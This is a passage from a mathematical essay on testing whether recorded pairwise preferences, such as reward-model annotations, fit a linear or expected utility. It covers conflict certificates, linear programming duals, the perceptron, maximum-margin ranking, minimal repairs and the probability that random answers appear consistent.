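The differences A − B and D − C sum to zero, so no utilities for the three prizes fit both choices. The certificate gives the two differences equal weight. An even mixture of A and D pays nothing with probability 45%, 1 million with probability 50% and 5 million with probability 5%, and so does an even mixture of B and C.

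The four lotteries are all different, so the two choices form no cycle. An extra feature would remove the conflict, like the feature for tone in the chatbot example. It could equal 1 for a certain prize and 0 for a risky one, but the resulting utility would no longer be an expected utility.

The conflict does not even depend on knowing the probabilities. Suppose the prizes depend on which of 100 numbered tickets someone draws:

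| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

On each ticket, the chosen lotteries A and D together pay the same two prizes as B and C. The choices therefore conflict whatever probabilities the person assigns to the tickets. They violate a condition that *Constructive Decision Theory* calls statewise cancellation. Under this condition, if two lists of options pay the same collection of prizes in every possible state of the world, a person cannot prefer each option in one list to its counterpart in the other.

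We can write this version as a cone condition by giving each combination of a ticket and a prize its own feature, which equals 1 if the option gives that prize on that ticket and 0 otherwise. Expected utility is then one way of choosing the weights, with each weight equal to the probability of the ticket times the utility of the prize. A certificate with these features therefore rules out every expected utility, whatever the probabilities.

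### When the probabilities are unknown too

An expected utility may not exist even when there is no such certificate. A linear utility can give each combination of state and prize any weight, but in an expected utility that weight must be the product of an unknown probability and an unknown utility. One part of Fishburn's book assumes that the probabilities are known, and another derives both the probabilities and the utilities from the person's preferences.

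A small example shows how much changes. Shapiro (1977), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Expected Utility Maximization*, considers tickets that pay one prize if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. Write (book, pen) for a ticket that pays a book on heads and a pen on tails. With concrete prizes, the choices in his example are:

1. (book, pen) over (mug, pen);
2. (book, mug) over (mug, book);
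3. (plant, pen) over (mug, pen);
4. (mug, plant) over (plant, mug).

Choice (1) shows that she values the book more than the mug, so (2) shows that she considers heads more likely than tails. Choice (3) shows that she values the plant more than the mug, so (4) shows that she considers tails more likely than heads. No expected utility fits all four choices.

Yet with a feature for each combination of side and prize, the choices are consistent. For example, we can give the book and the plant a weight of 1 on heads, the plant a weight of 2 on tails, and every other combination a weight of 0. With these weights, the plant and the book are equally valuable on heads but not on tails, which is impossible if each prize has a single utility.

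Now let r be the odds of tails against heads, meaning the probability of tails divided by the probability of heads, and let B, M and P be the utilities of the book, the mug and the plant. After dividing by the probability of heads, the four choices require

B − M > 0, (1 − r)(B − M) > 0, P − M > 0, (r − 1)(P − M) > 0.

For any fixed r, these inequalities are linear in the utilities, so Gordan's theorem applies. If r is at least 1, weights of r − 1 on the first inequality and 1 on the second give a certificate. If r is at most 1, weights of 1 − r on the third and 1 on the fourth give one. Every value of r has a certificate, but no single certificate works for all values. Shapiro points out that testing one value at a time might therefore never end.

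The acceptable odds may also have gaps. Suppose she chooses (book, mug) over (plant, book), (plant, mug) over (mug, book), and (book, mug) over (mug, book). Adding the inequalities for the first two choices eliminates the plant and gives (1 − 2r)(B − M) > 0, while the third gives (1 − r)(B − M) > 0. Some utilities satisfy both when r is below ½ or above 1, but none do when r is from ½ to 1. A linear system cannot have such a gap, because its solutions form a convex set.

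*Conditions for Expected Utility Maximization* (Shapiro, 1979) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for finitely many states and prizes. The earlier paper works them out for two states by eliminating one prize at a time. In each inequality, the coefficient of the prize's utility is a polynomial in r. If this coefficient is Q > 0 in one inequality and −R < 0 in another, we multiply the first inequality by R and the second by Q, then add them, which cancels the prize's utility. Inequalities in which the coefficient is zero are kept unchanged.

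A coefficient can be positive, negative or zero depending on r, so the procedure has to assume a sign for each one and check that some positive r satisfies all the assumptions. The choices fit an expected utility exactly when at least one such assignment of signs does not lead to the contradiction 0 > 0.

Multiplying the inequalities can double the power of r at each step. Shapiro interprets these powers as repeated tosses, since two tails in a row have odds of r² against two heads. The conditions therefore also require the person to make consistent choices about repeated tosses. These extra choices are finite in number, and none of them involves utility.

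Shapiro writes that such conditions would ideally be constructive, reasonable as a demand on behavior, and free of repeated events. He concedes that his own fall short and suggests that any other necessary and sufficient conditions might do no better. He and Richter had shown that choices between simple tickets can reproduce any system of polynomial inequalities in r, so eliminating all the utilities may still leave an arbitrary polynomial problem in the odds.

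Ibeling and colleagues find the same divide in logical languages for probability. When statements involve only sums of probabilities, any that can be true have a solution in rational numbers, and deciding whether a statement can be true is NP-complete. Conditional probabilities introduce products, and then the only solution may be irrational. For example, if "A and B" has probability ½ and the probability of A given B equals the probability of B, then the probability of B is 1/√2. Deciding whether such statements can be true is complete for a class of problems that researchers conjecture to be harder than NP.

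## Testing a data set and locating the conflict

When the features are fixed in advance, each recorded preference is a linear inequality in the weights, so a single linear program can decide whether the data are consistent. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves large ones, in time that grows only polynomially with problem size. When the probabilities and utilities are both unknown, the constraints contain products of unknowns and are therefore not linear.

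### The linear program and its dual

For strict preferences with difference vectors z1, …, zn, the program is

maximize t subject to w·zi ≥ t for every i, and −1 ≤ wj ≤ 1 for every feature j.

For any fixed w, the largest allowed t is the smallest of the values w·zi. The program therefore finds the largest margin among weight vectors whose components lie between −1 and 1. Without these limits, doubling a separating vector would double t, and there would be no maximum. The optimal t is never negative, because w = 0 and t = 0 satisfy every constraint. If it is positive, the optimal w is a separating vector.

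To see what a zero optimum means, take any non-negative weights p1, …, pn that sum to one, and let v = p1z1 + … + pnzn. The smallest of the values w·zi is at most their weighted average, which is w·v. No component of w exceeds 1 in absolute value, so w·v is at most |v1| + … + |vd|. Every choice of p therefore gives an upper bound on t. The dual program looks for the lowest bound:

minimize |v1| + … + |vd|, where v = p1z1 + … + pnzn, over non-negative p that sum to one.

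Von Neumann's minimax theorem, used earlier in the game for positive feature weights, also shows that the two optima are equal. Here, one player sets each wj to 1 or −1, possibly at random, so her average choice can be any w that the program allows. The other player chooses a record, and she receives w·z. If he chooses records with probabilities p, her best reply gives each wj the same sign as vj and earns |v1| + … + |vd| on average. The optimal t is the largest average payoff she can guarantee, and the dual optimum is the smallest average payoff to which he can limit her.

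If the common optimum is zero, the best p makes every component of v zero, so p is a conflict certificate. Solvers usually return w and p together, and either one is enough to determine whether a linear utility can represent the preferences.

When the data mix strict preferences, weak preferences and ties, the constraints are w·z ≥ t for strict records, w·z ≥ 0 for weak records and w·z = 0 for ties. In the dual, the weights on the strict records sum to one, and an optimum of zero gives the certificate from Motzkin's theorem.

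Changing the units of the features can change the size of a positive optimum but not its sign. A very small reported optimum, such as 0.000000001, might therefore be truly positive or a rounding error. If exact arithmetic confirms that every w·zi is positive for the returned w, the data are consistent, however small the margin. Otherwise, one can take the records with clearly positive weights in p and solve the certificate equation for them exactly.

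### Solving the two programs by hand

For z1 = (2, −1) and z2 = (−1, 2), the constraints are 2w1 − w2 ≥ t and −w1 + 2w2 ≥ t. Adding them gives w1 + w2 ≥ 2t, and since neither weight exceeds 1, t is at most 1. The weights (1, 1) reach this limit, so the optimum is 1.

In the dual, weights p on z1 and 1 − p on z2 give the combination (3p − 1, 2 − 3p). When p is between 1/3 and 2/3, both components are non-negative and their absolute values sum to 1. Outside this range, one component is negative and the sum of absolute values is larger. The dual optimum is therefore also 1.

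The third comparison adds the constraint −w1 − w2 ≥ t. The left-hand sides of the three constraints sum to zero, so 3t ≤ 0 and the optimum is zero. Only w = 0 attains it, as with the three weak preferences earlier. In the dual, equal weights of 1/3 give v = (0, 0), which is the certificate found earlier.

### At most d + 1 comparisons

If a data set is inconsistent, at most d + 1 of its comparisons are needed to show a conflict, even if it contains thousands, as we saw for judgements about events. Inconsistency means that zero lies in the convex hull of the comparison vectors. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set of vectors in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of those vectors.

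To prove this, we remove comparisons from a long certificate one at a time, as we removed difference vectors when proving that the preference cone is closed. The only change is that the numbers we subtract must also sum to zero, so that the total weight stays the same. This adds one equation to the d equations for the features, so the limit is d + 1 instead of d.

A data set is therefore consistent exactly when every subset of at most d + 1 comparisons is consistent. This bound cannot be lowered in general, because the running example has two features (d = 2) and its three comparisons conflict even though any two of them are consistent.

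When no linear utility fits, someone auditing the annotations can reread a list of comparisons that together conflict. With two features, the list has at most three comparisons. The auditor may find a mislabeled pair, or a reason for the choice that the features leave out, such as tone. The list is less helpful for a reward model with 4,096 features, where a conflict can involve 4,097 comparisons.

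Such a list is most useful when it is minimal, meaning that removing any one comparison leaves the others consistent. *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs* (Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter, 2002) describes Gleeson and Ryan's discovery that, for strict preferences, the minimal conflicts correspond to the corners of the set of certificates whose weights sum to one. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, moves between corners, so the certificate it returns is minimal. Other methods may return a mixture of several conflicts.

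Amaldi and colleagues prove that removing any one comparison from a minimal conflict leaves difference vectors that are linearly independent. We can therefore choose w to give the remaining comparisons any utility differences we like. The certificate alone gives no reason to blame one comparison over another, so the auditor has to look at the answers themselves.

A minimal conflict may not be the smallest one in the data. Amaldi and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a conflict whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. In terms of preferences, their proof uses one strict preference and many reported ties, and the problem is to find the fewest ties that together contradict the strict preference.

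The linear program tests every set of d + 1 comparisons at once. Checking them one by one would be infeasible even for modest data, since 1,000 comparisons with ten features give about 2.4 × 10²⁵ sets of eleven. Random sampling doesn't help much either. If the data contain a single minimal conflict and it has eleven comparisons, only one of those sets contains it.

### Eliminating the weights one at a time

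Fourier–Motzkin elimination is older than linear programming and needs no optimization. It removes one weight at a time, as Shapiro's procedure removed one prize at a time, but here the coefficients are known numbers. For the running example, solving the three inequalities for w1 gives

w1 > w2/2, w1 < 2w2, w1 < −w2.

A suitable w1 exists exactly when the lower bound is below both upper bounds. The first pair of bounds requires w2 > 0 and the second requires w2 < 0, which is a contradiction.

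The steps also produce the certificate. Combining the first two bounds means adding half of z1 to z2, which gives (0, 3/2). Combining the first and third means adding half of z1 to z3, which gives (0, −3/2). These two vectors sum to z1 + z2 + z3 = 0. Ball proves his general theorem in the same way. Each new inequality is a non-negative combination of the original ones, so the final contradiction is too, and its multipliers form the certificate.

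When the data are consistent, elimination describes all the separating vectors. With z1 and z2 alone, these are the weights with w2 > 0 and w1 between w2/2 and 2w2. However, the number of inequalities can grow quickly, because each step pairs every lower bound with every upper bound. In the worst case, 100 inequalities become 2,500 after one step, about 1.6 million after two and about 6 × 10¹¹ after three.

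### The perceptron

The perceptron algorithm starts with w = 0 and checks one comparison at a time. If w·z ≤ 0, it adds z to w. It stops when w·z > 0 for every comparison. On z1 and z2, the first update gives w = (2, −1). Then w·z2 = −4, so the second update gives w = (1, 1), which separates the data.

The number of updates depends on the margin. Let R be the length of the longest difference vector, and let γ be the largest margin that any w of length 1 achieves. Each update replaces |w|² by |w|² + 2w·z + |z|², and w·z is not positive, so |w|² grows by at most R². After k updates, |w| is at most R√k. But w is the sum of the k difference vectors added so far, so w/k is a weighted average of the data, with length at most R/√k. If the data are consistent, every such average has length at least γ, because some vector of length 1 has a dot product of at least γ with every difference vector. Therefore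 γ ≤ R/√k, which rearranges to

k ≤ R²/γ².

For z1 and z2, R² = 5 and γ² = ½, so the perceptron makes at most ten updates. The bound is much larger for the annotator who breaks ties by brevity. If the data include all comparisons between whole-number scores from 0 to 10, then R² = 200, and the weights with the largest margin for their length are (11, 1), which give γ² = 1/122. The perceptron might then need as many as 24,400 updates to learn two weights.

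The updates never stop on inconsistent data. In the running example, the third comparison takes w from (1, 1) back to (0, 0), and the cycle starts again. But the updates still help locate the conflict. After k updates, the fraction made on each comparison gives weights that sum to one, and the same calculation shows that the weighted average of the difference vectors has length at most R/√k. As k grows, these weights approach a conflict certificate. In the example, they form an exact certificate after every third update.

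An approximate certificate does not prove that the data are inconsistent. If an auditor stops the perceptron early and the average has length ε, they learn only that γ is at most ε. A separating vector may still exist, but its margin can be no larger than ε. *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins* (2014) develops versions of Gordan's theorem that include the margin for this kind of analysis.

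*Margins, Kernels and Non-linear Smoothed Perceptrons* (2015) describes a related algorithm that von Neumann suggested to George Dantzig, who later studied it. On inconsistent data, it reaches an average of length ε within 1/ε² steps. The method in *On Accelerated Perceptrons and Beyond* (2022) needs about 1.5√(log n)/ε steps to find an approximate certificate, or about 1.5√(log n)/γ steps to find weights that reverse none of the comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons and γ = 0.01, finding such weights takes about 455 steps, while the perceptron's bound is 10,000 updates when R = 1. However, each step updates a weight for every comparison, while a perceptron update uses only one comparison.

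### Maximum-margin ranking

The perceptron stops at the first separating vector it finds, which depends on the order of the data. Maximum-margin ranking instead seeks the w of length 1 with the largest margin. This is equivalent to minimizing |w|² subject to w·zi ≥ 1 for every i. On consistent data, the solution is unique and points toward h, the point of the convex hull nearest to zero, which was used to prove Gordan's theorem. For z1 and z2, the solution is (1, 1). Limiting the length of w instead of its separate components changes which vector is chosen, but not whether a separating vector exists.

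When the data are inconsistent, no w satisfies all the constraints, so practical versions allow shortfalls. Teso, Passerini and Viappiani (2016), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning*, ask users to compare products such as laptop configurations and expect some inconsistent answers. They require w·zi ≥ μ − si for each comparison, where μ is the margin and si ≥ 0 is that comparison's shortfall. The objective increases with μ and subtracts a multiple of the total shortfall. For a reported tie, the shortfall measures how far apart the two utilities are. Further terms favor weight vectors with few nonzero components and help the system choose informative questions.

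In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues instead use a single shortfall ε for all comparisons. They learn rewards from comparisons of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, and require w·zi ≥ −ε for every comparison, with each reward between −1 and 1. Minimizing ε is the same as maximizing t in the linear program above, so on inconsistent data the minimum is zero and w = 0 attains it. They warn about this useless solution and allow a larger ε. To choose among the rewards that satisfy the constraints, they suggest using other information, such as the gap between expert and poor demonstrations.

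### Deleting the fewest comparisons

An auditor may want to know the smallest number of comparisons to remove so that a linear utility fits the rest. The removed set must include at least one comparison from each minimal conflict. Finding the smallest such set is much harder than finding a conflict.

Johnson and Preparata gave the original hardness result in *The Densest Hemisphere Problem* (1978). They asked which half of a sphere contains the most of n given points, or equivalently which w makes the most of the values w·z positive. The question apparently came from political science, where each point described a voter's preferences on d issues and w was a platform that might win a majority. They proved the problem NP-complete when the number of dimensions is not fixed, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest repair for every data set.

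The proof encodes a logic problem in the signs of the weights. Each variable is true if its weight is positive and false if it is negative. A condition such as "x is true or y is false" becomes a difference vector with 4 for x, −4 for y and 1 for an extra feature. Many additional vectors force the extra feature's weight to be positive and keep the other weights from being too small relative to it. A weight vector can then agree with the comparison only if the condition holds, so finding the largest consistent subset also finds the largest number of conditions that can hold together. The entries of all the vectors are −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 or 4, so the problem is hard even when the feature values are simple.

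The problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of features is fixed. For n comparisons and d ≥ 2 features, Johnson and Preparata give an algorithm whose running time is proportional to n^(d − 1) log n, and they recommend it for about four features or fewer. With two features, the algorithm takes little longer than sorting the comparisons by the direction of their difference vectors.

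How closely we can approximate the best repair depends on whether we count the comparisons kept or the comparisons deleted. If no difference vector is zero, we can choose a w that makes no comparison a tie, and either w or −w will agree with at least half of the comparisons. If the best repair deletes 100 of 10,000 comparisons, this method keeps at least half as many as the best repair does, but it may delete 5,000, which is 50 times the minimum. *On the approximability of some NP-hard minimization problems for linear systems* (1995) shows that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a number of deletions within any constant factor of the minimum.

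When there are few features, the d + 1 bound still gives a useful guarantee for a simple repair procedure, which finds a minimal conflict, deletes all its comparisons, and repeats until the remaining data are consistent. If this takes k rounds, no two of the k conflicts share a comparison, so every repair must delete at least k comparisons, at least one from each conflict. The procedure deletes at most (d + 1)k, which is at most three times the minimum when there are two features.

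For some data sets, it is also possible to find an exact repair, which removes every conflict by deleting as few comparisons as possible. One method keeps a list of known conflicts and finds the smallest set that contains at least one comparison from each conflict. If deleting that set leaves another conflict, the method adds it to the list and repeats the search. Amaldi and colleagues cite an algorithm of this kind, which works from a partial list because the number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially.

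### Penalizing the total shortfall

A cheaper alternative is to keep every comparison and minimize the total shortfall below 1. The linear program is

minimize s1 + … + sn subject to w·zi ≥ 1 − si and si ≥ 0 for every i.

The optimum is zero exactly when the data are consistent. Otherwise, it measures the total shortfall across the comparisons, not the number that fail.

Suppose the annotator compares four pairs of equally brief answers. In three pairs she chooses the answer that is one point more helpful, and in the fourth she chooses one that is five points less helpful. The differences in helpfulness are 1, 1, 1 and −5. Deleting the fourth comparison leaves three that any positive weight reproduces, so the smallest repair deletes one record. The total shortfall leads to the opposite choice:

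| Weight on helpfulness | Comparisons not reproduced | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| −1 | 3 | 6 |

The minimum is 3.6, at a weight of −0.2. This weight satisfies the fourth comparison, the only five-point one, and reverses the other three, because a positive weight adds five times as much to the fourth comparison's shortfall as it removes from each of the others.

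The dual program maximizes the total weight p1 + … + pn of a certificate p1z1 + … + pnzn = 0, with each weight between 0 and 1. Its maximum equals the smallest total shortfall. Here the best weights are 1, 1, 1 and 0.6, which sum to 3.6.

In the running example, equal weights of 1 form such a certificate, so the smallest total shortfall is 3. The utility weights w = (1, 1) attain this minimum with a shortfall of 3 on the last comparison only, and w = 0 also attains it, with a shortfall of 1 on each comparison. The program therefore doesn't distinguish a utility that fits two of the three comparisons from one that fits none.

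The better criterion depends on how the errors arose. If the annotator clicked the wrong button in the fourth pair, the size of the difference is irrelevant, and counting deletions makes more sense. If people mostly make mistakes when two answers are close, three one-point choices may be weaker evidence than one five-point choice, and the total shortfall reflects this. The logistic loss used to fit Bradley–Terry models also penalizes large reversals more than small ones. Nasipuri and colleagues attach the slack to options instead of comparisons.

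## What consistent data settle about unseen comparisons

Most uses of a fitted utility involve pairs of options that nobody has compared. Consistent data have many separating vectors, and these may rank a new pair differently. But they all rank some pairs the same way, and the preference cone C shows which pairs.

### Comparisons that follow from the data

Suppose the strict data z1, …, zn are consistent, and let v = φ(x) − φ(y) for a pair that nobody compared. Every separating vector ranks x above y exactly when v is a nonzero member of C, and y above x exactly when −v is.

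One direction is immediate, because a nonzero v in C is a sum of positive multiples of difference vectors, so w·v > 0 for every separating vector w.

For the other direction, suppose that no separating vector ranks y above x. Then adding a strict preference for y over x, with difference vector −v, makes the data inconsistent. By Gordan's theorem, there is a conflict certificate

p1z1 + … + pnzn − qv = 0.

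The weight q must be positive, because otherwise the p's would be a certificate of inconsistency for the original data, which are consistent. Dividing by q expresses v as a non-negative combination of the difference vectors, so v lies in C. Therefore, if neither v nor −v lies in C, some separating vectors rank x above y and others rank y above x. We call such a pair open, and call a pair settled if all separating vectors rank the same option higher.

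Montazery and Wilson (2020), in *Scaling-invariant maximum margin preference learning*, prove an equivalent result. The result lets us test whether the data imply a new comparison by adding the opposite preference and running the linear program again. If the enlarged data are inconsistent, the comparison is implied, and the certificate shows which records imply it. At most d records are needed, by the same reduction that showed C to be closed.

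In the running example, suppose the annotator has made only the first two choices, with difference vectors z1 = (2, −1) and z2 = (−1, 2). As found earlier by elimination, the separating vectors are then the weights with w1 positive and

1/2 < w2/w1 < 2.

Suppose one answer in a new pair has three more points of helpfulness and one fewer of brevity than the other. The difference vector is (3, −1) = (5/3)z1 + (1/3)z2, so every separating vector gives that answer the higher utility. For a against d, the difference vector is (1, −1) = (1/3)z1 − (1/3)z2. Both this vector and its reverse have a negative coefficient, so the data don't settle the pair. The weights (4, 3) and (3, 4) both fit the data, but the first ranks a above d and the second ranks d above a.

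The six answers form 15 pairs, two of which have recorded comparisons. Those two comparisons settle ten of the other 13 pairs, leaving open a against c, a against d, and c against e. Of the 16 rankings that a linear utility can produce, three agree with both comparisons. Two comparisons settle this many pairs only because there are just two features.

### Why the weights are never unique

Finitely many strict comparisons do not determine the direction of w if there are at least two features. As shown earlier, the dual cone contains a ball of radius s/L around any separating vector w, where s is the smallest value of w·z over the difference vectors z, and L is the length of the longest one. If w has length 1, we can tilt it in any direction by any angle less than arcsin(s/L), and it still separates the data.

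For z1 and z2, the unit vector in the direction (1, 1) has s = 1/√2, and L = √5. The vector can tilt by up to about 18 degrees either way, which covers the whole 37-degree wedge of admissible weights. So although a large margin makes the data easy to fit, it also leaves a wide range of weights that fit them.

Exact ties can fix the direction of the weight vector. If the annotator also called a and d equally good, w1 would have to equal w2, and only positive multiples of (1, 1) would remain. With n features, one strict preference and n − 1 exact ties are enough to fix the direction, provided the data are consistent and the ties' difference vectors are linearly independent.

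Aryal proposes the solid angle of the dual cone as a measure of how much ambiguity remains about a person's values. In the running example it is 37 degrees out of 360, and learning how the annotator ranks a and d would halve it. However, the angle depends on the units of the features. Multiplying all brevity scores by ten divides the admissible weights on brevity by ten and narrows the dual cone to about 8 degrees, although the annotator has told us nothing new. Rescaling does not change whether a pair is settled, because it stretches C and the new pair's difference vector in the same way.

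### What a maximum-margin rule adds

Montazery and Wilson point out that predicting only the settled comparisons may leave too many pairs undecided to be useful. Maximum-margin ranking decides every pair, apart from exact ties, by selecting one separating vector, but some of its predictions then depend on the units in which the features are measured.

In their example, three recorded preferences have the difference vectors (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). The maximum-margin weights are (1/2, 1/2), which give a new difference vector of (2, −1) a value of 1/2. If the first feature is multiplied by 2 and the second by 3, the recorded difference vectors become (4, 3), (2, 6) and (2, 3), and the maximum-margin weights become (2/13, 3/13). The new difference vector becomes (4, −3) and its value is −1/13, so the rule reverses its prediction even though the recorded choices are the same. A common way to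 standardize features is to divide each one by its range in the data, so a single extra option with an extreme score could have this effect.

Some data sets are not sensitive to feature units. For z1 and z2, for example, the maximum-margin vector gives both records a value of exactly 1 in any units, and the only weights that do this in the original units are (1, 1). Montazery and Wilson give a test for identifying such data sets.

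The maximum-margin weights also depend on the size of each recorded difference, even though a preference with difference vector 2z2 has the same implications in a linear model as one with z2. Replacing z2 by 2z2 changes the weights from (1, 1) to the direction (5, 4), which ranks a above d. Doubling z1 instead gives (4, 5), which ranks d above a. Montazery and Wilson prove that, up to a positive multiple, rescaling the records can produce exactly the separating vectors that lie in C. In the running example, every separating vector lies in C.

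They suggest trusting a maximum-margin prediction only if it stays the same under every rescaling of the features, the records, or both. In their example with three records, each new pair can be drawn as a line through the origin, and the possible directions of this line cover 180 degrees. The cone settles the preference for 37 of these degrees, and requiring agreement under every rescaling of the features settles it for 90. The extra predictions don't depend on the choice of units, but they still don't follow from the recorded preferences.

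### How often random answers pass the test

With many features, even meaningless answers can be consistent. Suppose an annotator ignores the options and tosses a fair coin to decide each of n comparisons. If any d of the difference vectors are linearly independent (or all of them, when there are fewer than d), the probability that the answers are consistent is

P(n, d) = [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

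where (m choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of m.

James Wendel published this formula in 1962, and Thomas Cover published a closely related counting theorem in 1965. Morrison (2013), in *From bocce to positivity*, derives the formula from a nineteenth-century result by Ludwig Schläfli. Each pair defines a plane of weight vectors that make its two options tie. The n planes cut the space of weights into R(n, d) regions, and each region corresponds to one consistent way of answering all n questions. The coin makes all 2ⁿ sets of answers equally likely, so P(n, d) = R(n, d)/2ⁿ.

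As in Cover's recurrence for rankings, a new plane splits R(n, d − 1) of the existing regions in two, so

R(n + 1, d) = R(n, d) + R(n, d − 1).

Starting from R(1, d) = 2 and R(n, 1) = 2, this recurrence gives twice the sum of binomial coefficients in the formula.

For two features and three comparisons, the probability is (1 + 2)/4 = 3/4. In the running example, the annotator could answer her three questions in eight ways, and six of these are consistent. The other two are the choices she made, whose difference vectors sum to zero, and the same choices with all three reversed.

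P(n, d) is also the probability of at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) uses this interpretation to study large numbers of vectors. If n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, and at most d − 1 heads is as likely as at most d − 1 tails. Exactly one of these must happen, so P(2d, d) = 1/2.

With three features, random answers to six questions are consistent half the time, but Morrison's table gives a probability of 0.019 for 13 questions. The drop is much sharper, relative to n, when there are many features. For a reward model with 4,096 features, the threshold is 8,192 comparisons. The normal approximation in the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives a probability of about 98% for 8,000 comparisons and about 1% for 8,400. So passing the test with 8,000 comparisons is almost no evidence that the annotator's choices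 had any connection with the features.

The same count shows how often consistent answers leave a new pair open. A new pair adds a plane, and the pair is open exactly when this plane passes through the region of weights that fit the recorded answers. The plane cuts R(n, d − 1) of the R(n, d) regions, so the new pair is open for a fraction R(n, d − 1)/R(n, d) of the consistent sets of answers, if each set counts equally. For 4,096 features, this fraction is 100% with fewer than 4,096 comparisons, about 98% after 8,192, one half after 12,288, and 11% after 40,960.

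### When the formula does not apply

Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, state the formula for random difference vectors under two assumptions. Reversing any of the vectors must leave their joint distribution unchanged, and any d of them must be linearly independent with probability 1. The vectors need not be statistically independent. Kabluchko and Tarasov prove the formula by moving the vectors gradually and showing that whenever one set of answers becomes consistent, another becomes inconsistent.

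The formula's assumption of linear independence can fail when questions share options. If the questions are x against y, y against z, and x against z, the third difference vector is the sum of the other two. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so random answers are consistent with probability at most 3/4, whereas the formula gives 1 if there are at least three features.

Cover's count of rankings shows the same effect in a larger example. For six options in general position with five features, linear utilities can produce all 720 rankings, so 720 of the 32,768 ways to answer all 15 questions are consistent, whereas the formula gives 2,942. As Morrison notes, unexpected linear dependence can only reduce the number of regions, so for random answers the formula gives an upper bound. When comparisons share options, transitivity also settles more pairs.

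Correlation between features matters only when one feature is an exact linear combination of the others, such as a word count recorded alongside separate counts of long and short words. The difference vectors then lie in a lower-dimensional space, and d should be the dimension of that space. If the correlation is not exact, the difference vectors usually remain linearly independent, and the formula still holds for random answers.

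Correlation between the features and the choices makes consistency more likely. If the annotator usually chooses the more helpful answer, the difference vectors point mostly towards greater helpfulness, so reversing some of them changes their distribution. For independent draws from a single continuous distribution, the probability of consistency is never lower than the formula's value. A real data set might therefore pass the test with far more than 2d comparisons because the features predict the choices.

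### Predicting choices and recovering weights

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik study how many comparisons a learner needs either to predict a person's answers to new comparisons or to recover the weights of her linear utility to within a small distance. They assume that she has such a utility and that its weights are non-negative and sum to one. In their passive setting, the learner does not choose the pairs, which are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

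Prediction is the easier goal. If the answers contain no errors, any separating vector works, because this is the well-understood problem of learning a half-space. The learner needs a number of comparisons roughly proportional to d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the error rate on new pairs below ε. The fraction of open pairs computed above falls at a similar rate, approximately as d/n once n is much larger than d.

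Prediction remains feasible with some kinds of noise, as long as few pairs have nearly random answers. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik argue that this holds for the Bradley–Terry model and for the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses a normal distribution instead of a logistic one. In both models, an answer is nearly random only when the two utilities are nearly equal, and such pairs are rare if the features are sufficiently spread out.

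A learner may be unable to recover the weights from error-free answers, however many comparisons it sees. Suppose one option in every pair is better on every feature. Anyone with non-negative weights then chooses that option, so the answers do not show which non-negative weights the person has. The learner can still predict every answer on new pairs from the same distribution, but the data do not help with a later choice between a more helpful response and a briefer one. Good performance on held-out comparisons is therefore not evidence that the weights are right.

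Noise can make the weights recoverable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an option that wins 73% of the time has a utility advantage of about 1, while one that wins 95% of the time has an advantage of about 3. An annotator who never made mistakes would choose the better option every time in both cases. An earlier result shows that the distance between the estimated and true weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), and Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik extend it to other noise models. This requires the difference vectors to vary in every direction and, for the Bradley–Terry model, the utility differences to stay bounded. The extra information comes entirely from the assumed link between utility and choice frequency, so if that link is wrong, the estimated weights can be wrong.

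### Choosing the questions

The learner can do much better by choosing which pairs to ask about. When the answers are error-free, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik use a binary search. Each question is a pair whose plane of ties cuts the set of remaining weights halfway along one axis, so either answer halves the set's extent in that direction. The number of questions is proportional to d log(√d/ε), where ε is now the permitted distance from the true weights. For ten features and a distance of 0.01, 72 questions are enough, eight for each of nine axes.

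In the running example, if the weights sum to one, z1 and z2 restrict w1 to between 1/3 and 2/3. Asking her to choose between a and d shows whether w1 is above or below 1/2. If she chooses a, the next question should have the difference vector (5, −7), whose weighted sum is positive exactly when w1 is above 7/12. Asking about a settled pair, such as e and a, would reveal nothing new about the weights.

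When answers are noisy, the method repeats each question many times and takes the majority answer. If there is no clear majority, the true weights must be close to the plane where the two options tie, and the search along that axis can stop. Repetition helps only if the errors are independent, and they may not be if an annotator remembers her previous answer.

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik also claim that this method needs far fewer answers than passive learning under the Bradley–Terry model, but their bounds do not support this. For difference vectors of fixed length, each question must be repeated a number of times proportional to d/ε², so the total number of answers grows as d²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. The passive bound grows only as d/ε² when the data vary enough in every direction. Choosing questions has a clear advantage when answers are error-free or when the available pairs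 leave some directions untested.

The binary search also requires two options with a prescribed difference in features. This is easy if the options are lists of scores that we can set freely, but much harder if the features are a language model's internal state, because we would have to find two texts whose internal states differ by a given vector. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik acknowledge this difficulty.

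Teso and colleagues avoid it by searching only among products that can be built. For each question, their program chooses two products and two weight vectors together. Both weight vectors should fit the recorded answers as well as possible, and each should give its own product a much higher utility than the other product. The plane of weights that give the two products equal utility then tends to divide the remaining weights fairly evenly, so either answer rules out a substantial part of them. The program also favors products with high utility under their own weights, so the questions concern products the user might want.

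## Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model to consistent and conflicting data

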